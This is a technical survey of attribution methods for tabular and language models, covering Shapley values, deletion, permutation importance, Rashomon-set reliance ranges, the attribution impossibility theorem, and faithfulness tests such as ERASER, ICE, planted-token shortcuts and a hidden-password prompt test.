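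Permutation importance needs a whole set of prompts. Suppose that in the bank's records the job field and the note always agree, half the applicants are pupils, and the model decides every real application correctly. The bank then shuffles the job field across applicants. A pupil who receives an adult's job is still correctly refused because of her note, but an adult who receives "student" is wrongly refused. Half the applicants are adults, and each has a one-half chance of receiving a pupil's job, so the expected error rate rises from 0 to a quarter.

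All of these errors come from prompts in which the job field is "student" but the note describes an employed adult, a combination that never occurs in the records. Permutation importance is nonzero only because it tests the model on these impossible applications. Conditional replacement always inserts a job that matches the note, so it gives a score of zero.

| Method | Job field | Note | Both as one unit |
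|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Surrogate, no penalty | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Permutation importance (error rate) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Conditional replacement (error rate) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The methods that give one half would give the same scores if each passage independently contributed half of the output. In that case, f = a/2 + b/2, and deleting one passage does lower the output by one half. A user therefore can't tell from Shapley values whether the model needs both passages or only one, but can find out by comparing single deletions with a joint deletion.

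Shapley values and surrogates also stop agreeing when there are three or more copies. If k passages state the fact and any one is enough, Shapley values and integrated gradients give each passage 1/k. In a surrogate, a passage makes a difference only when random deletion has removed all the others, so its weight is 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. With five copies, this is 0.06 instead of 0.20, and the penalty may reduce it to zero. With 32 random deletions, there is a 36% chance that no run removes all five copies, in which case the output is the same in every run and all five passages score 0. A surrogate fitted only to runs that delete at most two units would give 0 to each of three copies, however many runs it used.

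### What stands in for an absent feature

The calculations above treat an absent passage as missing text. For a table there is no such option, since a model that expects an income has to receive one. Shapley values for tables therefore average the output over possible replacements, and v(S) has two competing definitions:

- marginal: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with the absent features drawn without regard to x_S
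- conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over cases in which X_S = x_S

According to Biccari and colleagues, SHAP defines v by conditional expectations. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* argues for the marginal version instead.

The table compares three models that give identical outputs for every real application in the bank's records: 1 if both passages say that the applicant is at school and 0 if neither does. The first is f = a + b − ab. The second reads only the job field. The third returns a refusal score of 3 if only the note mentions school, because the contradiction may indicate fraud, and otherwise matches the first. The scores in the table are for an applicant who is at school. Each model's scores add up to one half because its output for this applicant is 1 and its average output over all applications is one half.

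| Model | Job field, marginal | Note, marginal | Job field, conditional | Note, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reads only the job field | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Suspects fraud | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditional Shapley values give the note half of the credit even when the model never uses it. They depend only on a model's outputs for real applications, so they can't distinguish the three models.

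Marginal values do distinguish the models, but only by testing contradictory applications. In the third row, they imply that "student" makes a refusal less likely. This is true in the sense that replacing it with an adult's job would make the model treat the application as suspicious, but no application in the bank's records has ever triggered that response.

Chen and colleagues say the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose of the analysis. Marginal values are true to the model because they show which text it uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they credit the job field and the note equally for carrying the same information.

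Deleting text avoids the choice of a replacement distribution, but the deletion can itself affect the output. If every form the bank processes has a job field, a form without one is unusual, and the model might refuse the application because it looks incomplete. The problem is smaller for documents that a search tool adds to a prompt, since their number varies and a prompt with one fewer document looks normal.

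### RISE and redundant context

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score designed for redundant prompts, called RISE. It measures how much information a part Cᵢ gives about the model's output T once all the other parts are known, then divides by the total for all parts:

RISE(Cᵢ) = I(Cᵢ; T | other parts) / Σⱼ I(Cⱼ; T | other parts)

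I is mutual information, so the score depends on how the parts vary over a set of prompts. Like conditional replacement, it credits a part only for information that isn't available elsewhere.

As a result, exact duplicates both score zero. Sengupta and colleagues prove this and present it as an advantage, because repeating an instruction doesn't inflate its importance. But it also hides the instruction completely. They motivate the method with a traveller who hears the same directions from two people, and say that the first person should get most of the credit and the second almost none. Their formula can't produce that result, because it gives both duplicates the same score of zero.

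Another of their propositions states that adding a redundant part leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged. This can't be true in general, because their own result on duplicates implies that adding a copy of an informative passage reduces that passage's score to zero.

The experiments are small and hard to interpret. They mainly use GPT-2, and the two central comparisons cover 20 and 30 examples. The first measures how much credit is split between duplicates, where lower is better. Attention scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and single deletion 0.73. But in a later table, RISE scores between 0.06 and 0.10 on the same measure.

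In the second comparison, RISE and single deletion both score 3.79 ± 5.48 for how much more the answer depends on the top-ranked parts than on the bottom-ranked ones, and both score 0.0139 ± 0.0749 for credit split between overlapping passages. Either the two methods behaved identically in this test or the table contains an error. In both cases, the comparison gives no evidence that RISE improves on deleting one part at a time.

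Sengupta and colleagues also criticise deletion for giving the question 92% of the credit in one prompt, where a simplified version of RISE gives it almost none. But a model can't answer a question it hasn't received, so the large deletion effect is real. An analyst interested only in the documents can leave the question out of the scoring.

The paper's appendix contains a more useful formula, which measures the information in a group of parts given everything outside the group. For the job field and the note in the bank's records, it gives one bit, which is all the information about the decision. As with joint deletion, the analyst first has to recognise that the two passages belong together.

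### When the model already knows the answer

A passage in the prompt can duplicate a fact the model learned in training, and no deletion from the prompt can remove the learned copy. In the formula f = a + b − ab, b is then fixed at 1, so f is 1 for any value of a. Shapley values and integrated gradients now give the passage zero rather than one half, as single deletion does, because they cannot remove the learned copy either.

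If the model has partly learned the fact, the passage's score shrinks but does not fall to zero. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 with the passage. If the probability without it is 0.05, the passage scores log(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. If the model has partly learned the fact and the probability without the passage is 0.60, the score is only 0.41.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this effect by controlling what models had learned. They fine-tuned (trained further) three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on cybersecurity documents. They paired each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions with six passages, three from these documents and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. They applied four attribution methods to the models before and after fine-tuning: ContextCite, TokenShapley,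 and two methods based on leave-one-out deletion, AttriBoT and TracLLM.

After fine-tuning, scores fell for the three methods that use the probability of the answer. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, as expected from a method that compares internal representations. The rankings also changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top ranks. Fine-tuning can alter a model in ways other than adding facts, so a model fine-tuned on unrelated text would be a useful comparison.

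Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training documents. They assumed that the model already knew any relevant passage that scored low. Their best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. They added this rule themselves, and the scoring methods were not designed for the task. A passage can also score low because it is irrelevant or because another passage repeats it, which helps explain the failure.

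Passages often overlapped even before fine-tuning. In the largest model, keeping only the passage that ContextCite ranked first recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the full context, while removing just that passage lost only 7% of the gain. The other passages evidently contained much of the same information, as in the example with the job field and the note.

Whether a passage should score low when the model already knows its content depends on what the score is meant to measure. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider a low score correct, because an answer that comes from training knowledge shouldn't be attributed to the context. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage which supports the answer should keep its score whatever the model knows, since software might otherwise discard evidence that a user needs to check the answer. The first view fits the definition of contributive attribution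 better. The concern about discarded evidence is reasonable, but it calls for corroborative attribution, which looks for supporting text directly.

A low deletion score also doesn't prove that the model makes no use of a passage, because the model may be able to answer without it. An analyst can check this by running the question with no passages. If the model still gives the answer, deletion can reveal little, and the analyst can instead keep the passage but change the fact in it, such as the year of an event. If the answer changes to the new year, the model uses the passage. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the passage, or information learned in training may have overridden it.

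## Equally accurate models that rely on different inputs

Each score in the previous sections describes one trained model. When inputs are correlated, training could have produced other models that predict just as well but rely on those inputs differently. Measuring one model more accurately doesn't show how much the others rely on each input.

### Three models with the same predictions

Suppose that a dataset contains two identical features, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, and that the outcome is their sum plus noise. These three models fit the data equally well:

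| Model | Permutation importance of x₁, x₂ | Gradient for x₁, x₂ | Both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 8, 0 | 2, 0 | 8 |
| 2x₂ | 0, 8 | 0, 2 | 8 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 8 |

Every score in the table is correct. The first model does not use x₂, and the second does not use x₁. But the models make the same prediction for every example, so more data of the same kind would not give a reason to prefer one. The joint score is 8 for all three because their predictions differ only when x₁ and x₂ differ, and shuffling the pair together keeps x₁ and x₂ equal. Conditional replacement and refitting also give all three models the same scores, but only because both methods give every feature a score of zero.

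The model 10x₁ − 8x₂ also makes the same predictions, and its permutation scores are more extreme, at 200 and 128.

Real features are rarely identical, so one linear model usually fits best, but many others fit almost as well. Suppose the noise has variance 1, so the best model, x₁ + x₂, has an expected squared error of 1. The table gives the range of permutation scores over all linear models with an error of at most 1.1.

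| Correlation | Score of x₁ | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 3.1 to 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 to 5.6 | 6.4 to 8.8 |
| 0.99 | 0 to 20.8 | 6.7 to 9.2 |

At a correlation of 0.99, a good model can depend heavily on x₁ or not use it at all. The joint score varies far less, because any good model must use the information that the correlated inputs share.

### Model class reliance

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the whole range of reliance instead of a single model's value. The analyst chooses a class of models F, a reference model and a tolerance ε, and keeps every model that is nearly as accurate as the reference:

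R(ε) = { f in F : e_orig(f) ≤ e_orig(f_ref) + ε }

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in this set. If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and the analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class depends on it. The second table above shows these ranges for linear models, measuring reliance as a difference in loss.

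Fisher and colleagues used a stand-in model for COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, and considered all models of the same type whose loss was at most about 10% higher than the stand-in's. Reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, prior offences and felony charge ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Every one of these models therefore relied more on the second group of inputs than any of them did on the first. This gap is less certain once sampling error is included, because the 95% intervals (1.00 to 1.73 and 1.62 to 3.96) overlap slightly.

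These ranges apply to COMPAS only if the class contains a good model that relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does, directly or through unmeasured proxies. Nobody outside the company can check this. Prior offences may also be a partial proxy for race, so the scores could still depend on race even if reliance on the race column is low.

The lower limit of 1.00 means that a model in this class can predict the COMPAS score about as well without using race or sex.

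Finding the range requires a search over all good models. Fisher and colleagues show how to do this for linear and kernel models, but describe it as an open problem for neural networks. An analyst can instead collect a sample of good models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares feature rankings from the best tree, the best 100 trees and the best 10,000. On a dataset called bank, the ranking from 10,000 trees had a rank correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from the best tree and 0.64 with the ranking from 100 trees. On a diabetes dataset, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.89. A modest sample can therefore be much more informative than the single best model, though it may miss the extremes of the range.

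### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all of the following properties:

- **Faithful:** it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- **Complete:** it orders every pair, with no ties.

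The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which is that for any two features in a correlated group, the first scores higher in one model and the second scores higher in another. The models 2x₁ and 2x₂ are such a pair. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say x₁ above x₂. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for the model 2x₂. But x₂ scores higher in that model, so the ranking is not faithful to it. Putting x₂ above x₁ leads to the same contradiction with 2x₁.

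Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem with the proof assistant Lean. The proof is short because the theorem already assumes that the models rank the features in different orders, so its practical relevance depends on when that assumption holds. It holds when two features play interchangeable roles in the population and the class of models treats them alike, since swapping the features in any model then gives an equally accurate model with the scores swapped. Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable. The theorem also doesn't show how often training produces each order, because one exceptional model is enough to satisfy the assumption.

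Each order of the two features has a probability of one half under stronger assumptions, namely that the features are interchangeable, the training algorithm treats them alike, and exact ties never occur. Caraker and colleagues also estimate how unequally a model divides its reliance between the features, and these estimates depend on the type of model.

Gradient boosting builds decision trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on x₁, it removes much of the signal that x₁ shares with x₂, so later trees gain less from splitting on x₂. Caraker and colleagues assume that the trees capture this signal completely and that a feature's score is proportional to its number of splits. The favored feature then scores 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much as the other, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.3 times as much when ρ is 0.9. In their simulations,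 the ratio of split counts was only 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for depth 6. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. The Lean proof confirms that the formula follows from the assumptions, but not that real boosted trees satisfy them.

Caraker and colleagues argue informally, without testing it, that the imbalance between x₁ and x₂ shrinks as a random forest gains trees, because the trees train independently and some favor x₁ while others favor x₂. Even if they are right, retraining the forest can easily reverse the order of two inputs that score 1.01 and 1.00, though the change hardly matters when the scores are that close.

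### How often rankings change in practice

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They ranked each model's features by average absolute SHAP value and examined all pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, three or more of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

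A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair of features, including a pair in which neither feature matters much, so the figure doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. Datasets with many features have many pairs, which helps explain why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because a test with 20 models will miss many borderline cases. But the test can also overstate instability. By their calculation, a pair on which only 5% of models disagree with the majority has a 7.5% chance of appearing unstable. If a dataset had 50 such pairs and they were independent, the chance that at least one would appear unstable is 98%.

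Correlation makes rankings unstable mainly when the correlated features are also similarly important. In data on breast tumours, two measurements of size, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed in 48% of model pairs. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but one is clearly more important, and their order differed in only 2%. In a set of 32,581 real loans, none of the three correlated pairs of features was unstable.

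When equally accurate models rely on different inputs, the choice of model can change the reasons people are given for a decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43% would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used.

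On the breast tumour data, 91% of feature pairs were unstable under permutation importance, compared with 41% under SHAP. Some of this instability is probably measurement noise. In the main experiments, each model had its own split into training and test data. When Caraker and colleagues used the same split for every model, the number of unstable SHAP pairs fell from 162 to 102. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates measurement noise from the effect of retraining by either retraining the model or recomputing the scores of one fixed model with new random seeds. On its two larger datasets, recomputing the scores caused more disagreement than retraining. An analyst should therefore score the same model several times before attributing a changed ranking to retraining.

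### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie when the remaining difference could be due to chance. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), which also studies DASH, simply averaging importance over independently trained models is enough to remove most of the bias toward whichever feature a boosted model happens to use first, at least when the true relationship is linear.

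Importance scores averaged over a collection of models may not match those of any single model in it. If training produces 2x₁ and 2x₂ equally often, the average permutation score is 4 for each input, but 2x₁ has scores of 8 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and 2x₂ has the reverse. Averaging the two models' predictions instead gives x₁ + x₂, which has a score of 2 for each input.

The number of models required depends on how close the features are. If Δ is the difference between their expected scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models, keeping the chance of a wrong order below 5% takes about:

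M = 2.71 σ² / Δ²

For worst perimeter and worst area, this is about 120 models. Averages over 25 models still gave conflicting orders for the two features 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no conflicts with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so repeated averages may have used the same models each time. When two features are equally important, Δ is zero and no number of models can settle their order, so the method must allow ties.

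A researcher can also report how often each ranking occurs, for example that x₁ ranked first in 13 of 25 models. Caraker and colleagues claim that every method must give up either stability or completeness, but their claim does not cover probabilistic rankings like this one.

### Evidence from language models

Few researchers can pretrain a large language model 25 times, so they have mostly repeated fine-tuning, which takes much less compute. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 copies of a small language model for each task, changing only the random seed, and kept a subset with statistically indistinguishable accuracy. They scored the words in each text by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the tokens. They measured how closely each model's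 scores correlated with the average scores of the others.

In one task, every sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name alone determined the label. The models' scores agreed almost perfectly. When a random word replaced "James", so that the second label depended only on the absence of "John", the correlation between their scores for that label fell to around 0.7. Scores also agreed more closely when models sorted astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than when they sorted news from opinion articles. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the abstracts contain more words that identify the subject on their own, but the two tasks also differed in language, text length and accuracy. These results fit the theory that good models can rely on different mixtures of words when many words carry some of the information, but must all use the same word when it is the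 only one that does.

Caraker and colleagues ran their own experiment on DistilBERT, another small language model. They ranked tokens by how much attention they received and checked whether neighbouring tokens kept the same order across versions of the model. In ten versions made by adding random noise to the attention weights, 88% of 59 neighbouring pairs were unstable, including the pair "not" and "bad". Only 14.5% were unstable across five versions fine-tuned with different seeds.

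The lower figure is more relevant because it comes from actual training. Caraker and colleagues take the 88% to represent the full range of equally good models, but they report no accuracy figures for the noisy versions, which may have been worse. Five seeds are very few, since a single model that differs from the rest makes a pair unstable. Caraker and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and do not claim that the theorem extends to attention. Attention is also a poor substitute for attribution. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found that average attention to each sentence was very similar across five open models, but explained less than 1% of the variation in deletion effects for a typical pair of models.

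### Auditing one model or drawing general conclusions

An auditor of a single deployed model can often ignore the theorem. The bank judges its applicants with one particular model, and a ranking can be both faithful to that model and complete. Suppose the model uses only the job field, while a retrained version would use only the note. Averaging the results for the two models would suggest moderate reliance on both inputs and hide that an applicant can change the decision by misstating her job. An audit can be right about the model in use even though training might have produced either one. Caraker and colleagues argue that auditing one model for reliance on a proxy for race amounts to a coin flip, which is true only of the training process. The audit does need repeating when the bank retrains the model or the provider updates it.

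For the same reason, when a company doesn't provide the log-probabilities or internal access that a method needs, an auditor can't safely substitute another model that gives the same answers. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models on 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, deleting one sentence of the prompt at a time. For a typical pair, one model's log-odds for "yes" explained 72% of the variation in the other's, but its deletion effects explained only 45% of the variation in the other's deletion effects. Part of the agreement on predictions came from both models answering correctly, and among questions that both got right, the gap could reverse. Still, 45% is too low for one model's deletion scores to substitute for another's.

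Stability matters much more to someone drawing conclusions about the data or about language models in general. If a researcher finds that one fine-tuned model relies more on job titles than on notes, training with another seed might reverse the result. The researcher should repeat the fine-tuning with several seeds. If the claim concerns language models in general, the researcher should also start from several pretrained models, because runs that differ only in their fine-tuning seed share the same pretraining. If the order of two correlated inputs keeps changing, the researcher can still report their joint importance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes building models whose attributions always use the same list of concepts and the same baseline. This makes scores from different training runs easier to compare, but the runs may still divide credit differently.

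## How attributions are tested on language models

An attribution can be right about one model even if a retrained model would rely on other words. Checking this is hard because nobody knows beforehand which words a language model relied on. Researchers call an attribution faithful if it matches what the model does, and plausible if it looks convincing to people. Most tests of faithfulness change the prompt according to the attribution scores and measure how the output changes, so they have many of the same problems as the attribution methods.

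### Removing or keeping the top-scored tokens

Suppose an attribution method has scored every token of the loan prompt, and the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90. A tester takes the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and runs the model twice more, once without these tokens and once with only these tokens. Two differences summarise the result:

comprehensiveness = P(refuse | full prompt) − P(refuse | prompt without the top tokens)

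sufficiency = P(refuse | full prompt) − P(refuse | top tokens alone)

If the probability is 0.35 without the top tokens and 0.80 with them alone, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.10. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important tokens should change the output, and low sufficiency, because those tokens should be nearly enough by themselves. According to Sarpong and Commey, DeYoung and colleagues codified both measures in the 2020 benchmark ERASER. The 20% is arbitrary, so testers often try several shares. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, uses the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens.

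In a similar test, Nguyen removed tokens in order of their attribution scores, or added them back in that order, and compared the results with those from random orders. The attribution order beat random orders for 91% of outputs when tokens were removed and 78% when they were added. Random orders are a weak baseline because they use no information about the model. Nguyen also checked whether attributions did better on this test when their scores added up to the change in output, a property of integrated gradients called completeness. The rank correlation between the error in the sum and the advantage over random orders was −0.26 for removal and −0.22 for addition, so scores that add up correctly are only slightly more likely to pick out the right tokens.

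### When the test resembles the method

A comprehensiveness test that removes only the top token measures the same thing as leave-one-out deletion, so no other method can beat deletion on it. This shows that the test and the method use the same definition of importance, but not that the definition is good.

Deletion tests put methods that define importance differently at a disadvantage. For example, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses conditional replacement for single tokens. It averages the probability of the response over every token that could stand in the same place, weighted by the probability the language model assigns to each one given the rest of the prompt. As with other conditional scores, a token that is easy to guess from context scores close to zero. Deleting that token might still change the output a lot, and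 a deletion test would then count the low score as a mistake. In the paper's examples, the heading "Question" was a single token and scored high, while "Passage" was split into two tokens and scored lower. One likely reason is that each half of "Passage" makes the other easy to guess.

Deletion can also lower the output for reasons unrelated to the evidence in the prompt. Suppose one method gives its highest scores to "16" and "school", and another gives them to the colons and field labels. Deleting "16" and "school" lowers the probability of "refuse" to 0.50. Deleting the colons and labels lowers it to 0.30, because the prompt no longer looks like a loan application and the model gives more probability to other replies. The second method does better on the test, although a loan officer would learn nothing about the applicant from its scores. Forests have the same problem when shuffling forces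 them to extrapolate.

The method of comparing outputs can also favor one attribution method over another. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests scores for whole sentences by generating new text and comparing it with the original. When the comparison used embedding similarity, methods that select sentences by the words they share with the answer did better because of that overlap. Removing the selected sentences had a limited effect for every method, since the models could write plausible text from memory.

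### Early warnings and retraining

Researchers noticed these problems before today's language models existed. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. People given the reduced inputs became less accurate. Feng and colleagues attribute the models' unchanged predictions to overconfidence and to sensitivity to small changes. A few words can therefore pass a sufficiency test without containing anything a person would recognise as evidence.

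One remedy, which Sara Hooker and colleagues (not the Hooker of the forest simulations) proposed in 2019, is to retrain the model on damaged inputs so that they become familiar. The tester removes the top-scored features from both the training and test data, trains a new model, and measures how far its accuracy falls. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, point out that retraining takes a lot of computation and is not always practical.

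Retraining also changes what the test measures, as it does when researchers train models on shuffled text. The job field and the note might both show that an applicant is at school. If an attribution correctly ranks the job field first, removing that field from all the data may leave the new model's accuracy unchanged, because the new model can use the note. The correct attribution then fails the test. Madsen and colleagues later removed tokens iteratively. If the tester recomputes the scores after each round, the note should move to the top once the job field is gone, and removing the note too should lower the accuracy.

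Hase, Xie and Bansal argued in 2021 that unfamiliar inputs cause problems beyond the tests. According to Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's summary, scores computed on such inputs partly reflect the model's prior tendencies instead of what it learned from the data. A user who wants to know which words drove a decision would not expect the scores to reflect those tendencies.

### ICE: two operators and a random comparison

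*ICE*, by Basu and Chakraborty (2026), measures how much a test's result depends on the way it removes text. It covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: judging the sentiment of short film reviews (SST-2) and long ones (IMDB), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and sorting news by topic (AG News). For 500 examples per task, the test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and removes or replaces the other 80%. It then calculates the share of the original prediction that remains:

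share retained = (score with top tokens kept − score for empty input) / (score for full input − score for empty input)

In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty input 0.50. The attribution method selects "gorgeous" and "seductive", which score 0.72 when everything else is deleted. They therefore retain (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the difference. The same calculation is then repeated for 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that retain a smaller share than the selected tokens, so a method no better than chance should score about 50%. Under ICE, a win rate above 55% counts as positive evidence of faithfulness.

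Instead of deleting tokens, a test can replace them with tokens drawn from other examples. The review might become "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61 and retains only 39%. In the example, the win rate falls from 92% to 68%.

Of these tests, this replacement operator is the most similar to permutation importance. Both draw new values from other examples without regard to the rest of the input, and both keep the number of inputs the same. However, permutation importance usually replaces one feature and keeps the rest, while ICE replaces most of the text and keeps a few tokens. ICE is also designed to exclude replacement words that point to a particular answer, whereas shuffling the job field can give a schoolgirl a pensioner's job that favors the opposite decision. ICE describes replacement as an in-distribution alternative to deletion, but tokens drawn one at a time rarely form a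 sentence, while a job field swapped between two applications still contains a real job.

Changing the operator moved 5 of the 28 results for attention scores across the 55% threshold:

| Model and task | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek, short reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
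| Llama 3.1, long reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |

The 44-point fall for Llama 3.2 is unusually large, since the median difference between the operators across all 28 results was about 3 points. Three of the five changes in the table involve rates fairly close to the threshold. On long reviews, replacement gave higher win rates than deletion for four of the seven models. One plausible reason is that deleting 80% of a long review leaves a badly damaged text.

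With deletion, the attribution's win rate against random tokens was below 50% in 18 of 56 settings (seven models, four tasks, and attention or gradient scores). Gradients account for 14 of the 18. In several examples, the highest gradient score went to "a" at the start of a review rather than to adjectives such as "heartfelt". But about half of the 18 win rates lie between 45% and 50%, so those attributions may be no worse than chance. The clearest failure is GPT-2's gradient on sentence pairs, with a win rate of 29.5%.

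Even that figure depends on the prompt. In a separate check on sentence pairs, GPT-2's gradient had a win rate of 14.7% with one wording of the instructions and 68.6% with another, a larger change than any caused by switching operators. GPT-2 answered correctly only 31% to 34% of the time with these prompts, about as often as if it had guessed at random among three answers.

The random comparison may be ICE's most useful contribution. Basu and Chakraborty also scored individual steps in models' written reasoning and compared the win rates with ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. Across 120 combinations of model, task and measure, the two approaches disagreed in 53, and in 49 of those only the ordinary score was positive. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on short reviews, comprehensiveness was an apparently excellent 0.86, but removing almost any part of the reasoning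 did similar damage, and the win rate was 20%.

ICE also compared the top-scored tokens with words that people had marked as important in the sentence pairs. The overlap had almost no correlation with the win rate (an absolute value below 0.04 for all three models tested). An attribution that agrees with human judgement is therefore no more likely to pass this test.

### Planted shortcuts

A tester can avoid judging attributions by damaged text if the right answer is known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, arranged this by teaching classifiers an artificial rule:

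1. Add new tokens to the vocabulary, such as "#0" and "#1", that never occur in ordinary text.
2. Copy some training examples, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each label according to the rule. In the simplest rule, "#0" means negative and "#1" means positive.
3. Train one model on the original data and another on the data with the added examples.
4. Test both on new examples that contain the tokens. The model that saw the rule should be right almost every time, and the other should be at chance.
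5. Check whether each attribution method gives the planted tokens the highest scores.

The models passed the fourth step. Their accuracy was at least 99.7% after training on the rule and 50% without that training, so the trained models must have relied on the planted tokens.

Two harder rules used pairs of tokens. In one, "#0" or "#1" determined the label only if a third special token was also present. In the other, the order of "#0" and "#1" determined the label. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT and an LSTM (a recurrent network) on short film reviews. LIME is a perturbation method that fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on texts with random deletions, here 3,000 altered versions of each text.

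| Model and method | One token | Token with context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
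| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM. On a two-token rule, a method that finds one planted token and misses the other scores about 0.5. Implementation details also affected the scores. For BERT, averaging a token's slopes instead of taking their norm reduced the share of planted tokens found to between 0.34 and 0.46. The table's figures for integrated gradients use a mask token as the baseline in BERT and the unknown-word token in the LSTM. With a baseline of zeros in BERT, integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input.

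This test is much more conclusive than comprehensiveness, but the problem is easier because a unique token decides the label every time, whereas the evidence in a loan application is scattered and overlapping. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once, so the results may vary with the random seed. And a tester has to retrain the model to plant a rule this way.

### A password in a long prompt

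Researchers can test attributions without retraining by planting a fact in the prompt. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. After confirming that the model answered correctly, they calculated each attribution method's hit ratio, the share of its total score that falls on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question.

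They tested seven existing methods and give exact figures for six: the gradient norm, gradient times input, AT2, TokenSHAP, AtMan and TDD. AT2 learns from deletions how to weight attention heads, TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, AtMan suppresses the attention that each token receives, and TDD uses the model's predicted token distributions. Their own method, ABO, searches for additions to the attention scores that make the answer more likely, with a penalty on the total.

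| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama-2-7B, 4,000 | Mistral-7B, 1,000 | Mistral-7B, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.5% | 1.9% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
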